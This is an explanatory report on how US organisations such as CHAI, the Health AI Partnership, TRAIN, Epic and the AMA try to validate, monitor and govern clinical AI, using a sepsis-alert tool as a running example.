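# The Coalition for Health AI and rival efforts to govern clinical AI in the United States

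## What is the Coalition for Health AI, and what did it propose to test?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model to inform or carry out part of patient care. In the United States, health systems, the organisations that run hospitals, usually decide which of these tools to use, often with little outside evidence that a tool works on patients like theirs. Axios reported in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) that health systems faced growing pressure to adopt AI but had no formal system for evaluating it. Two years later, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), told Hughes in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026) that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that the tools work, rather than policy.

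The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including some software, but many algorithms never need its authorisation, as Fierce Healthcare noted in *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. In 2023, CHAI, a nonprofit of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, proposed to fill this gap with a national network of independent testing sites. It dropped the plan in early 2025.

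### The basic terms, applied to one tool

One example of clinical AI is a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat best when they catch it early. The tool runs through the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital uses to keep patient records. It uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold.

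A hospital considering this tool wants to know how many real cases it would catch and how many of its alerts would be false. **Validation** means measuring both on a set of patient data. The vendor may have used records from large city hospitals, and the results may not hold in a rural one. **Local validation** means taking the same measurements with the patients and working routines of the hospital that will use the tool. **Monitoring** means repeating the measurements once the tool is in use, because patients, record-keeping and the software all change.

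The vendor can set out its results in a **model card**, a short standard document describing what the tool is for, what data it was built on, how it performs and where it fails. **Certification** is a third party's formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. A certificate might apply to the sepsis tool, the company that tested it, or the hospital that runs it, and the difference matters a good deal. **Accreditation** is recognition that a whole organisation meets the standards of a body like the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. **AI governance** covers the committees, rules and checks the hospital uses to choose, approve and monitor the sepsis tool.

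### From volunteer group to nonprofit

Spring 2022 is the best-supported date for CHAI's public launch. Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* gives March 2022, and CHAI's early progress update, apparently written in autumn 2022, gives "this spring". Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Anderson helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, but that date probably refers to the founders' earlier work together. CHAI's update names Anderson, John Halamka of Mayo Clinic Platform, Michael Pencina of Duke and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as cofounders.

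In March 2024 the group relaunched as a nonprofit with Anderson as chief executive. Halamka chaired the first board, which also included Pencina, Horvitz, Nigam Shah of Stanford and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Coalition for Health AI Names CEO, Directors, Advisory Boards*. CHAI (2024) announced 24 founding partners. Seventeen were hospitals or health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Kaiser Permanente and Mass General Brigham. Three were other nonprofits, including the National Health Council, a patient-advocacy group. The other four were the companies Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft left in late 2025, after federal health officials turned publicly against CHAI.

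Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement under which CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, "pledged $1.25 million to the organization". That wording could mean $1.25 million each or in total. One startup told the outlet that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

Published figures for CHAI's membership vary. CHAI counted more than 1,500 member organisations in March 2024. Orr-Ewing (2025), its director of strategy and policy, put membership at 5,000, with three-quarters of members defining themselves as "industry". Those slides are dated January 2025 but describe events of June 2025, so they must have been written about a year later than the date given. In April 2026 CHAI described itself as having "more than 3,000 members" in a press release from Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. CHAI admits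 individuals as well as organisations, which may explain some of the gap. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) is a better guide to its working size. It reports over 200 health systems, roughly 1,000 people active in work groups, and fewer than ten staff.

### The assurance-lab proposal

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues published the plan in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, under the title *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. Their starting point, as Applied Clinical Trials recounted in *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, was that the many existing studies of AI models each used their own criteria, so a hospital could not compare one algorithm's results with another's. An assurance lab would be an independent site that evaluated tools for many hospitals by common methods. It would test tools from EHR vendors, other developers and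 hospitals that had built their own.

Large academic hospitals would host the labs. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford as sites. The JAMA paper favoured a public-private partnership, but it also listed local, government-run and commercial labs as alternatives, and suggested starting with a few labs that tried different approaches. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* argued that a lab at every hospital would put small health systems at a disadvantage, and that labs run by large AI developers would be ethically awkward.

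Each lab would hold patient data representing its own part of the country. If the developer of the sepsis tool hoped to sell to hospitals with mostly urban Black patients, it could test the tool at a lab with records of such patients that were new to the tool.

The lab would then evaluate the tool at up to three levels:

1. It would measure the tool's accuracy and bias for the specific use, here predicting sepsis.
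2. It would break the results down by subgroup of patients, since a good average can hide poor performance in, say, older women.
3. It would study clinicians working with the tool, and simulate what would follow from acting on its output under a hospital's actual policies and staffing. A tool that raises forty alerts a shift is of little use on a ward whose nurses can answer ten.

The results would go into a public registry. Anderson compared the scheme to *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, and expected about 30 labs to be set up during 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. In October 2024, CHAI added in *Building Trust in Health AI* that it would certify the labs against ISO 17025, a standard meant to ensure that they were competent and free of commercial conflicts. The labs would also keep monitoring tools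 after deployment, and they would complement local validation rather than replace it.

### What members could not settle in October 2024

About 32 member organisations had shown interest in becoming labs by August 2024, and CHAI promised to announce the first two by the end of the year. Fierce Healthcare reported that when about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas that October, they were still asking who the customer was.

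They agreed that a developer preparing for FDA review would want its model tested first and would pay for it. They disagreed about who should pay when a hospital was considering buying a tool. One doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should, because buyers already bear the cost of their own testing. Others thought a vendor that paid would raise its price to cover the cost, and might expect an endorsement in return. The doctor also suggested splitting the cost, with the developer's share rising over time. Hospitals that build tools only for their own patients might have no use for an outside lab. Duke, Mayo and Stanford, the proposed hosts, are among the most prolific builders of such tools.

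It was also unsettled how to handle conflicts of interest. The likely labs were existing AI companies, health systems and academic centres, many of which make or sell AI. Republican lawmakers had already objected that large members might judge smaller competitors. A CHAI staff member pointed to manufacturing, where a lab may test its own products if it discloses its interests in great detail. Participants also worried about handing intellectual property to a lab inside a rival institution. One participant doubted that a single lab could cover products as different as "a microwave, a boat and an airplane". But a lab that specialised in one kind of imaging algorithm might not earn enough to survive.

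### Why CHAI dropped the labs

Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed near the beginning of 2025. He recalled no single decision, but he remembered a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more. He concluded from conversations like this that CHAI had misjudged demand, and that clinicians cared more about monitoring models after deployment than about testing them before purchase.

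That explanation is plausible but incomplete. CHAI had listed monitoring among the labs' own functions only months earlier, so a demand for monitoring did not by itself rule labs out. The lack of a customer probably mattered as much. A lab testing on its own data set is also poorly placed to notice when a sepsis tool starts making errors in someone else's hospital. Federal hostility is a weaker explanation, because officials did not publicly attack CHAI until October 2025.

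CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025. Even then, Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead" and said the difference was one of "naming conventions". He has since called the lab concept a misstep.

### Vendors in place of labs

The new arrangement also differed in substance. The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) defined an "assurance resource" as any tool, software program or platform that helps customers validate AI, which included governance software as well as testing services. CHAI would certify the company offering the resource, soon known as an assurance resource provider. The company had to disclose conflicts of interest and either pass an outside audit of its data security or be working towards one. If it sold validation reports, it had to use CHAI's testing frameworks, such as the one for sepsis prediction.

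The certificate covered the provider's competence, so a hospital could not treat it as an evaluation of any particular AI tool. Results would have been public under the lab plan, but the handbook kept them confidential unless the customer agreed to release them.

The nearest thing to a lab appeared in May 2025, when BeeKeeperAI, a software company, joined with the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta to test algorithms for chronic heart failure. CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI* page describes the procedure. The developer specifies the data its model needs. The medical school assembles the records and attests that they meet the specification, and both sides declare their conflicts of interest. The model then runs inside the school's own secure computing environment, so the developer never receives the patient records and the school never gets access to the model's design.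 The platform logs every run.

In design, this is close to what the JAMA paper proposed. But at launch no models were in testing or in the pipeline, Fierce Healthcare reported in *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said that many startups were less ready than they claimed, and that another validation "could create waves" for those already selling a product. His remarks support Anderson's view that demand for this testing was low, at least among developers. The service also did not offer hospitals local validation. Mount Sinai is an investor in BeeKeeperAI, which CHAI's page discloses but which fits poorly with the idea of an independent lab.

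The next providers CHAI added, in June 2025, were further from the original idea. Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum help hospitals manage the AI they already have. Mara Lederman of Signal1 described clients going from 50 tools to 100 to 300 while using procedures designed for pilot projects. Such software can help a hospital keep track of its sepsis tool once the tool is running, but it does not provide an outsider's judgement on whether to buy the tool.

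In February 2026 a Signal1 representative told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked the companies to stop using the word "certified" immediately, as it turned the scheme into a broader Partner Program. Partners now attest that they follow CHAI's recommended controls, and CHAI reviews the attestation with them, according to a press release from Credo AI, which joined that spring. The release also recommends that anyone deploying the software verify the controls first.

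Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* that CHAI "has certified two assurance labs". These are most likely BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, two software companies that Gizmodo named as certified assurance resource providers in *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. CHAI certified both companies after it had abandoned the lab network, and it never opened the regional labs it had proposed.

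### The model card and CHAI's current work

CHAI's model card lasted longer than the labs. Work groups of vendors and customers negotiated the minimum a developer should disclose, and settled on high-level descriptions of the training data and methods. The card "does not require" companies to reveal their intellectual property, Anderson told Gizmodo. A hospital reading the sepsis tool's card could therefore learn what kind of records the vendor had used, but could not check the vendor's figures from the card alone. CHAI is collecting the cards in a registry meant for the public, which it launched in beta with founding partners in late 2025.

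Since the change of course, CHAI has mainly produced guidance on governance. In May 2026 it released playbooks in eight domains (CHAI, 2026), which build on guidance it had written with the Joint Commission. The Joint Commission's own new certificate covers a hospital's governance, not its individual AI tools. In the second half of 2026 CHAI published a testing framework for ambient AI, which is software that drafts notes from a patient's visit. It also released a playbook on AI intake, started a programme to help public health agencies use generative AI, and convened a cybersecurity work group with guidance due by the end of the year.

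## How do the Health AI Partnership, TRAIN and Epic help hospitals test AI themselves?

Hospitals have no national labs to turn to, so a hospital that wants evidence from its own patients has to produce it. Three efforts offer help. The Health AI Partnership (HAIP), led from Duke, advises hospitals on choosing and overseeing tools. The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN), a group of health systems with Microsoft as its technology partner, aims to have members share what they learn about results. Epic, whose EHR runs in many large US hospitals, offers free software that measures how a model performs.

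### Why a good test result may not carry over

Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 10% of the patients at one hospital and 2% at the other.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
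| Cases caught | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| All alarms | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

In the first hospital, nearly half the alarms are correct. In the second, a nurse answers about six false alarms for each real case and may well stop responding to them. The share of alarms that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients with the disease.

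Local testing is useful because *s* and *c* also change from place to place, as patients differ and so do the habits of the people who record their care. If only *p* varied, a central lab could publish *s* and *c*, and any hospital that knew its own *p* could work out the rest.

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known example. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an outside validation covering 38,455 hospitalisations at a large academic health system. The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a working alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

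Other models perform better at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's sepsis model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* calls the results robust and mentions that they required months of data preparation. A hospital cannot tell from a vendor's figures whether a model will work well on its own patients.

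A central test can still compare several tools on the same records and identify the worst. It can also include enough patients from small groups to show whether a tool works poorly for them. But it cannot show whether a particular hospital's data reach the model in the form it requires, or whether the night staff have time to respond.

Local validation has a weakness too, because small hospitals see few cases. The second hospital in the example has only 20, and catching 16 of them is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity between about 58% and 92%. Many hospitals also lack the people to do the work. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) drew on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators. It concluded that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the safety risks of clinical AI, and that no procedures for managing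 those risks are widely used.

### The sepsis study at UC San Diego

Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer at UC San Diego Health, called national assurance labs "necessary but not sufficient" in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*. He said vendors should develop their algorithms on representative data, and hospitals should monitor what happens when their own staff use them. As evidence, he cited a study he had co-written on COMPOSER, a sepsis model the university developed.

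Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared patients treated before and after two emergency departments switched the model on. The study included 6,217 adults with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the change and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The alert went to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and in over half of cases the nurse said they would notify a doctor immediately.

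After the launch, 9.5% of the sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without the tool, and the widely quoted 17% fall in mortality is the relative difference between those two figures. Before the launch, the actual rate was 10.3%, so the raw fall was about 8%. More than half of the reported effect therefore depends on the estimate that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

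The study had no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves more low-income and uninsured patients. The researchers did not measure harm, such as unnecessary antibiotics, to patients who triggered an alert without having sepsis. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

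Longhurst told Fierce Healthcare that the algorithm accounted for 20% or 30% of the improvement. He credited the rest to local context, meaning training the model on local patients, sending alerts to the right team and teaching the staff. That split is his opinion, since the hospitals introduced everything together and the study could not measure the effect of each part. In the institute's report, Anusha Prakash of Duke put the AI's share of a successful deployment at about 15%, also without a calculation. The difference between the two San Diego hospitals, which ran the same model, is consistent with context mattering a great deal, but it could also be due to chance.

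UC San Diego has since changed the tool. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a second step in which a language model weighs 19 possible diagnoses for patients whose COMPOSER score is uncertain. The 2024 mortality figures are for the earlier version, which shows why monitoring has to continue after a successful study.

### The Health AI Partnership

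Duke Health, Mayo Clinic, the University of California, Berkeley, and the law firm DLA Piper founded the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) in 2021 with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which funded it. They planned a 12-month project ending in a free online curriculum, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership*. HAIP continued beyond those 12 months and had more than 35 member organisations by 2026.

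The Health AI Partnership's guidance came from an interview study of how health systems decide to adopt AI, *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2023). Kim, Boag and colleagues cited antibiotics as a warning. By their count, almost 75 years passed between Alexander Fleming's identification of the harms of resistance and the first organised efforts to control it.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) interviewed 89 people, usually for about an hour each. Seventy came from HAIP's partner sites, and the other 19 were outside experts, more than half of whom specialized in bias. Each interview covered four stages of using an AI tool: identifying a problem and buying a product, developing or adapting it, fitting it into clinical work, and managing it afterwards. The team kept recruiting until further interviews produced no new themes, then sorted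 the answers into eight decision points. The first is choosing a problem worth solving before considering products.

The sample leaned towards large, well-staffed organisations and technical people. Of the 70 interviewees at partner sites, 34 built or ran technology and 12 were front-line clinicians. The study documents how experienced health systems make these decisions, but it did not test whether a hospital that follows the eight steps ends up with safer tools.

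HAIP has developed more detailed guidance on the same steps. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* sets out 37 procedures for checking whether an existing tool could worsen health inequities, and 34 for a new one. A newer framework is broader than a typical model card and more useful to a purchasing team. It lists what a hospital should ask a vendor to disclose, including the total cost of ownership, how the vendor stores data, and who maintains the tool after purchase.

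#### Five providers with few resources

From September 2024 to September 2025, HAIP's Practice Network tested whether this advice could help organisations that had never adopted such a tool. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) lists the five participants: Health Center of Southeast Texas, the University of Minnesota's Community-University Health Care Center, North Country Healthcare, San Ysidro Health and WakeMed. The first four are federally qualified health centres, clinics that receive federal money to treat underserved communities. WakeMed is a community hospital in North Carolina.

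Each participant chose its own project. Two adopted software that drafts visit notes, and San Ysidro chose a tool that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The other two picked products from EHR vendors, according to *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*. By elimination, these were a sepsis predictor and a model that predicts missed appointments. HAIP and ten other organisations advised them through mentoring, office hours and meetings with peers.

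San Ysidro shows why such help might matter. About 12% of its patients have diabetes, but only 47% of them had been screened for retinopathy. An earlier attempt to introduce AI had failed. "It wasn't the vendor, it was us," said Sonia Tucker, San Ysidro's vice president for population health. The organisation had to convince its chief executive and set up data governance before trying again.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reported that by the end of the year, three of the five participating organisations had piloted their tools and the other two were preparing to. A survey found that AI knowledge at the organisations had increased by 53%. Participants had struggled to interpret vendors' data and had little power to negotiate prices, and cost remained a barrier for all five.

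These results are reasonable for a first attempt, but they describe progress towards using AI rather than its effect on patients, and the knowledge figures come from participants' own ratings. An independent evaluation was under way. The bigger problem is scale, since eleven organisations advised five and the country has thousands of similar providers. HAIP has interviewed about 40 leaders in California to prepare for regional cohorts and is discussing options with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health. Duke's 2026 report describes further cohorts as planned and names no participants.

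### TRAIN and its shared registry

TRAIN began in March 2024 with 16 health systems, including Duke, Johns Hopkins, Cleveland Clinic and Vanderbilt. Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2024) gives it four aims:

- Members share good practice on using and monitoring AI, and on the skills this requires.
- They register the AI they use in care or operations through a secure website.
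- They get tools for measuring outcomes before and after deployment, including results for subgroups of patients.
- They build a "federated national AI outcomes registry" to share among themselves.

"Federated" means patient records stay where they are. In a typical federated system, each hospital runs the same analysis on its own data and sends out only summary figures, such as the number of alerts, confirmed cases and deaths. TRAIN's founders promised that members would share neither patient data nor algorithms.

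Such a registry could solve the small hospital's problem of having too few cases. If the tool caught 160 of 200 cases across ten hospitals with 20 cases each, the plausible range for its sensitivity would shrink from 58–92% to about 74–85%. Pooling works only if the hospitals define a case in the same way and the tool performs similarly in all of them. If its performance varies, the pooled figure would hide the local differences that a hospital needs to know about.

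Little of what TRAIN has produced since is public. It expanded to Europe with six institutions, including Erasmus MC in the Netherlands and Helsinki University Hospital (Sanità Digitale, *TRAIN cresce in Europa per un'AI sanitaria sempre più responsabile*). In May 2025 JAMA published two short commentaries. *Launching the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network (TRAIN)* (Embí, Rhew and colleagues, 2025) introduced the American network 14 months after its launch, and *Moving Toward Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (van Genderen, Kant and colleagues, 2025) introduced the European one. No findings from TRAIN's outcomes registry appear to be public. Members may be learning from the registry privately, but other hospitals cannot judge whether it works.

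TRAIN's registry overlaps with CHAI's public registry of model cards, since both are meant to record which AI tools exist and how they perform. CHAI's contains descriptions from developers, while TRAIN's is meant for members and would contain results from actual use. A hospital choosing a sepsis tool would want to read both, and linking the two registries would make them more valuable than either is alone.

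### Epic's seismometer

Epic announced its testing software, now called seismometer, in April 2024 and released it for free on the code-sharing site GitHub the following month. Seth Hain, an Epic executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the slowest part of validation is data mapping, which means finding each item the test needs in the hospital's records and matching it to the model's output. The software automates that step.

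To test the sepsis tool, a hospital would need the score the model gave each patient, the time of any alert, the treatment that followed and whether the patient had sepsis. Seismometer arranges this information in the same layout for every model, so the hospital can use the same charts for models from Epic, from other vendors or built in-house. Staff can filter the results by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and look at interventions and outcomes alongside the model's accuracy.

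The software cannot fix errors in the underlying records. If nobody diagnosed a case of sepsis, a correct alert will look like a false one. The same may happen when a nurse acts on an alert early enough to prevent the illness. Hospital staff must also decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Epic aimed the software mainly at data scientists and clinicians, and small hospitals often have no data scientists.

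The first version of Epic's validation tool could assess predictive models, which produce a score or a category, but not generative AI, such as software that drafts notes. Corey Miller of Epic said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* that the company planned to cover more kinds of model. By November 2025 Epic had published a second package, evaluation-instruments. It may be part of that expansion, but its public listing includes no explanation of its purpose.

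There is little public evidence of seismometer in use. *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (Gamble, 2025) reported that Michigan Medicine had used seismometer to validate its sepsis model, but gave no performance figures. University of Michigan researchers had earlier documented how much worse Epic's sepsis model performed than Epic had reported.

Duke and the University of Wisconsin planned a more formal trial, which Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) described as a HAIP study of testing and monitoring AI locally. They have since carried it out with Epic, using an Epic model, in use at both universities since 2017, that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They presented the findings at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference, probably in 2025. Duke's summary concludes that the software lets both rich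 and poor organisations validate models independently, but it reports no accuracy figures. A trial by two large academic centres working with the vendor can show that the method is feasible, but it is a poor test of whether a rural hospital could manage it alone.

#### Should a vendor supply the test?

Critics see a conflict of interest in Epic's role because Epic sells AI models and dominates the system hospitals use to run them. Miller replied that the software is "completely agnostic to any of our code" and works on models Epic did not help build.

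The open code helps allay fears of a rigged test, because outsiders can inspect the calculations and the hospital runs them on its own patients. It does less to address concerns about Epic's influence. Hospitals are likely to look at the measures Epic puts on the first screen, and mapping data may be easiest for models already inside Epic's system. A hospital can reduce both risks by choosing its measures before it opens the dashboard.

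Epic's commercial interest is also less unusual than the criticism implies. Microsoft sells AI to hospitals and supplies TRAIN's technology. Mark Sendak, one of HAIP's original project leaders, now runs Vega Health, which plans to bring AI tools built at Duke to community and rural hospitals. These ties don't prove bias, but it is hard to find experts in this field who have no commercial interest in it.

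### Are these groups rivals?

The same organisations appear repeatedly. The table lists only roles named in public announcements, so a dash does not rule out ordinary membership.

| Organisation | CHAI | HAIP | TRAIN | Seismometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Health | Founding partner | Founder | Founding member | Tested it |
| Mayo Clinic | Founding partner | Founder | – | – |
| Microsoft | Founding partner, left in late 2025 | – | Technology partner | – |
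| Kaiser Permanente | Founding partner | Early partner site | – | – |
| Mass General Brigham | Founding partner | – | Founding member | – |
| University of Wisconsin | – | Member site | Founding member | Tested it |
| OCHIN, which supplies technology to community clinics | – | Early partner site | Collaborator | – |

TRAIN began as a complement to CHAI, not a rival. Michael Pencina, who helped found CHAI and leads Duke's work in TRAIN, said at TRAIN's launch that its members would use CHAI's guidelines "to build practical tools that make responsible AI a reality". Nigam Shah, another CHAI cofounder, welcomed TRAIN in the same announcement. Duke Health's *Partnerships & Collaborations* calls TRAIN the "practical implementation arm" complementing CHAI's work. Microsoft's departure from CHAI may have loosened the connection between the two, since TRAIN still depends on the company.

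The word "rival" fits CHAI and the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) somewhat better. Both publish guidance on how a hospital should govern AI, and both have created forms for vendors to fill in. A small hospital is unlikely to adopt both sets of materials, so the two groups compete for its attention even though Duke and Mayo helped found both. HAIP's advantage is that it has worked through its advice with five providers that had few resources.

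CHAI and Epic had the clearest disagreement. In spring 2024, when CHAI was promoting national labs, Epic argued that hospitals should validate AI on their own patients and workflows. CHAI never claimed that labs could replace local validation, and Epic's position on that point has largely prevailed. HIMSS, a health technology association, notes that the guidance CHAI wrote with the Joint Commission in 2025 emphasises local validation and monitoring.

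HAIP and Epic collaborate, as the Duke and Wisconsin study shows. TRAIN and Epic could become competitors, because TRAIN promises its members tools for measuring outcomes and checking subgroups, and Epic's seismometer already does both. Their work could also be complementary. If hospitals used seismometer's shared schema to produce their figures, a federated registry could compare the results.

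## What do the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society add?

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) address two questions that measuring a sepsis tool's performance does not settle: who is liable when the tool misses a patient, and what the hospital should do when its accuracy falls. The AMA, which lobbies for US doctors, has detailed positions on liability. DiMe, a nonprofit founded in 2019, publishes guides for hospitals on choosing, testing and monitoring a tool.

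### What the AMA asks for

The AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to express its view that software should assist doctors, not replace them. It adopted its first AI policy in 2018, and its board approved new principles in November 2023, after generative AI became popular.

According to its own summary of those principles, the AMA asked the government for a coordinated approach across agencies and for laws requiring transparency about how AI is built. It wanted developers to design for privacy from the start and hospitals to have governance policies before adopting generative AI. It also wanted disclosure whenever AI directly affects a patient's care.

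The current version appears in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. The House of Delegates, which sets AMA policy, adopted it on 12 November 2024. It builds on the 2023 principles and goes into much more detail:

- The government should set national rules, because voluntary compliance "is not sufficient".
- Before a sale, developers should disclose where their training data came from, how complete and diverse the data are, how accurately people labelled them, and how the tool performs in similar hospitals.
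- Hospitals should not use AI whose risks they are unable to manage. When AI affects a decision about care, the patient should be able to ask a clinician for a further review.
- A "qualified human" should be able to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences. The AMA defines this as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI.

That definition fits awkwardly with the sepsis tool at UC San Diego, which alerts a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. Read strictly, the policy would require a doctor's involvement in a process that the hospital designed to save doctors' time.

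Disclosure to patients was the contentious part. When AMA delegates discussed a draft in mid-2024, critics objected that hospitals would have to tell patients about every algorithm in the electronic health record, which would amount to burdensome informed consent. The AMA responded by limiting disclosure to AI that directly affects medical decisions at the point of care and by distinguishing disclosure from informed consent.

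The AMA's policy guides its lobbying but does not bind developers or hospitals, and many of the policy's demands would need new laws or regulations. A hospital could still write the disclosure list into its contracts, and the AMA advises buyers to think carefully before using a tool whose developer withholds the information. The policy does not mention CHAI, but its position on voluntary compliance conflicts with CHAI's approach, which relies on developers and hospitals choosing to take part.

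### Who should be liable?

The AMA's general rule is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. It applies the rule to several situations:

- If someone mandates an AI system in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk, whoever issued the mandate should bear all the liability.
- Developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat patients should accept liability for the systems' failures and insure themselves against it.
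- Nobody should pay for AI sold under a contract that stops customers from discussing its flaws. Whoever imposes or enforces such a "gag clause" should be liable for any harm.
- Doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it.

If a hospital orders its doctors to give antibiotics whenever the sepsis tool raises an alert, the doctors cannot correct the tool's mistakes, so the AMA would hold the hospital responsible. Responsibility is less clear if the alert appears in the EHR by default. The AMA says employed doctors worry that they have no real choice about such tools, but a doctor can overrule an alert, so the rule on mandates would probably not apply.

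These are proposals for what the law should be, but the AMA is more cautious about what courts will do. It warns that doctors who plead ignorance of a system will probably weaken their own defence. Choosing a tool with no evidence of clinical validation could also expose them to a legal claim.

The AMA has an obvious interest in this debate. It supports the federal ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but opposed making doctors liable under it. Its general rule is reasonable but hard to apply to a tool like the sepsis alert. The developer knows the model and the hospital knows its patients and staff, so it may be unclear which was best placed to prevent an error.

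### Explainable AI and insurers' algorithms

In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors using an AI tool rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. In June 2025 the House of Delegates decided that AI for clinical use should normally be explainable. Robeznieks (2025) reports in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* that a tool qualifies only if a suitably trained person can understand its explanation and act on it. An independent third party, such as a regulator or a specialty medical society, should judge whether it does, rather than relying on the developer's claim.

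The sepsis tool might show that a rising heart rate and falling blood pressure pushed up a patient's score, and a nurse could check both at the bedside. But the explanation would not show how often the tool's alerts are right, and the AMA accepts that explainability is no substitute for evidence such as randomised trials. The third party would judge only the explanation, not the whole tool, so its job would be narrower than that of CHAI's proposed labs. The proposal would also give a role to specialty societies, many of which belong to the AMA's network.

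The AMA is also stricter than CHAI about trade secrets. CHAI's model card lets developers keep their intellectual property private, whereas AMA policy holds that protecting that property should not outweigh the need for an explanation.

In June 2026 the AMA announced further policies on doctors' judgement and on health insurers. It wants AI to be an assistive tool in patient care. It plans to work with regulators, developers and specialty societies on standards for showing the evidence behind a tool's advice.

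The AMA opposes insurers using AI in place of a doctor's review when deciding whether to cover treatment. It wants insurers to disclose the reasoning, data and guidelines behind a denial, and it wants audits every year and after any significant change to a model. The AMA had earlier cited ProPublica's reporting that tools used by the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review per claim. Hospitals cannot validate an insurer's software locally, so outside audits would cover tools that the efforts at Duke, Microsoft and Epic do not.

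### Following the sepsis tool through DiMe's playbook

The Digital Medicine Society released *The Playbook: Implementing AI in Healthcare* on 8 October 2025. It made the guide with Google for Health and more than 30 other organisations, including Kaiser Permanente and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems join Google to launch AI adoption playbook*.

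A hospital using DiMe's *Implementing AI in Healthcare* would first ask whether it has a problem with sepsis that AI could help solve, and it might decide to wait. In *The Missing Middle of Healthcare AI*, Bam, Kappen and Goldsack recommend starting with common, lower-risk uses and moving on to clinical decisions once staff have experience.

If the hospital went ahead, it would compare products. DiMe's *AI tool evaluation essentials* advises asking other hospitals for candid feedback and watching nurses try each tool. It also advises asking vendors about their training data, checks for bias and results for different groups of patients.

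The next step, described in DiMe's *Plan the foundation*, is to set up two groups. A task force runs the project and includes a front-line user and a patient or family representative. A governance committee approves the validation plan and makes the final decision on whether to use the tool.

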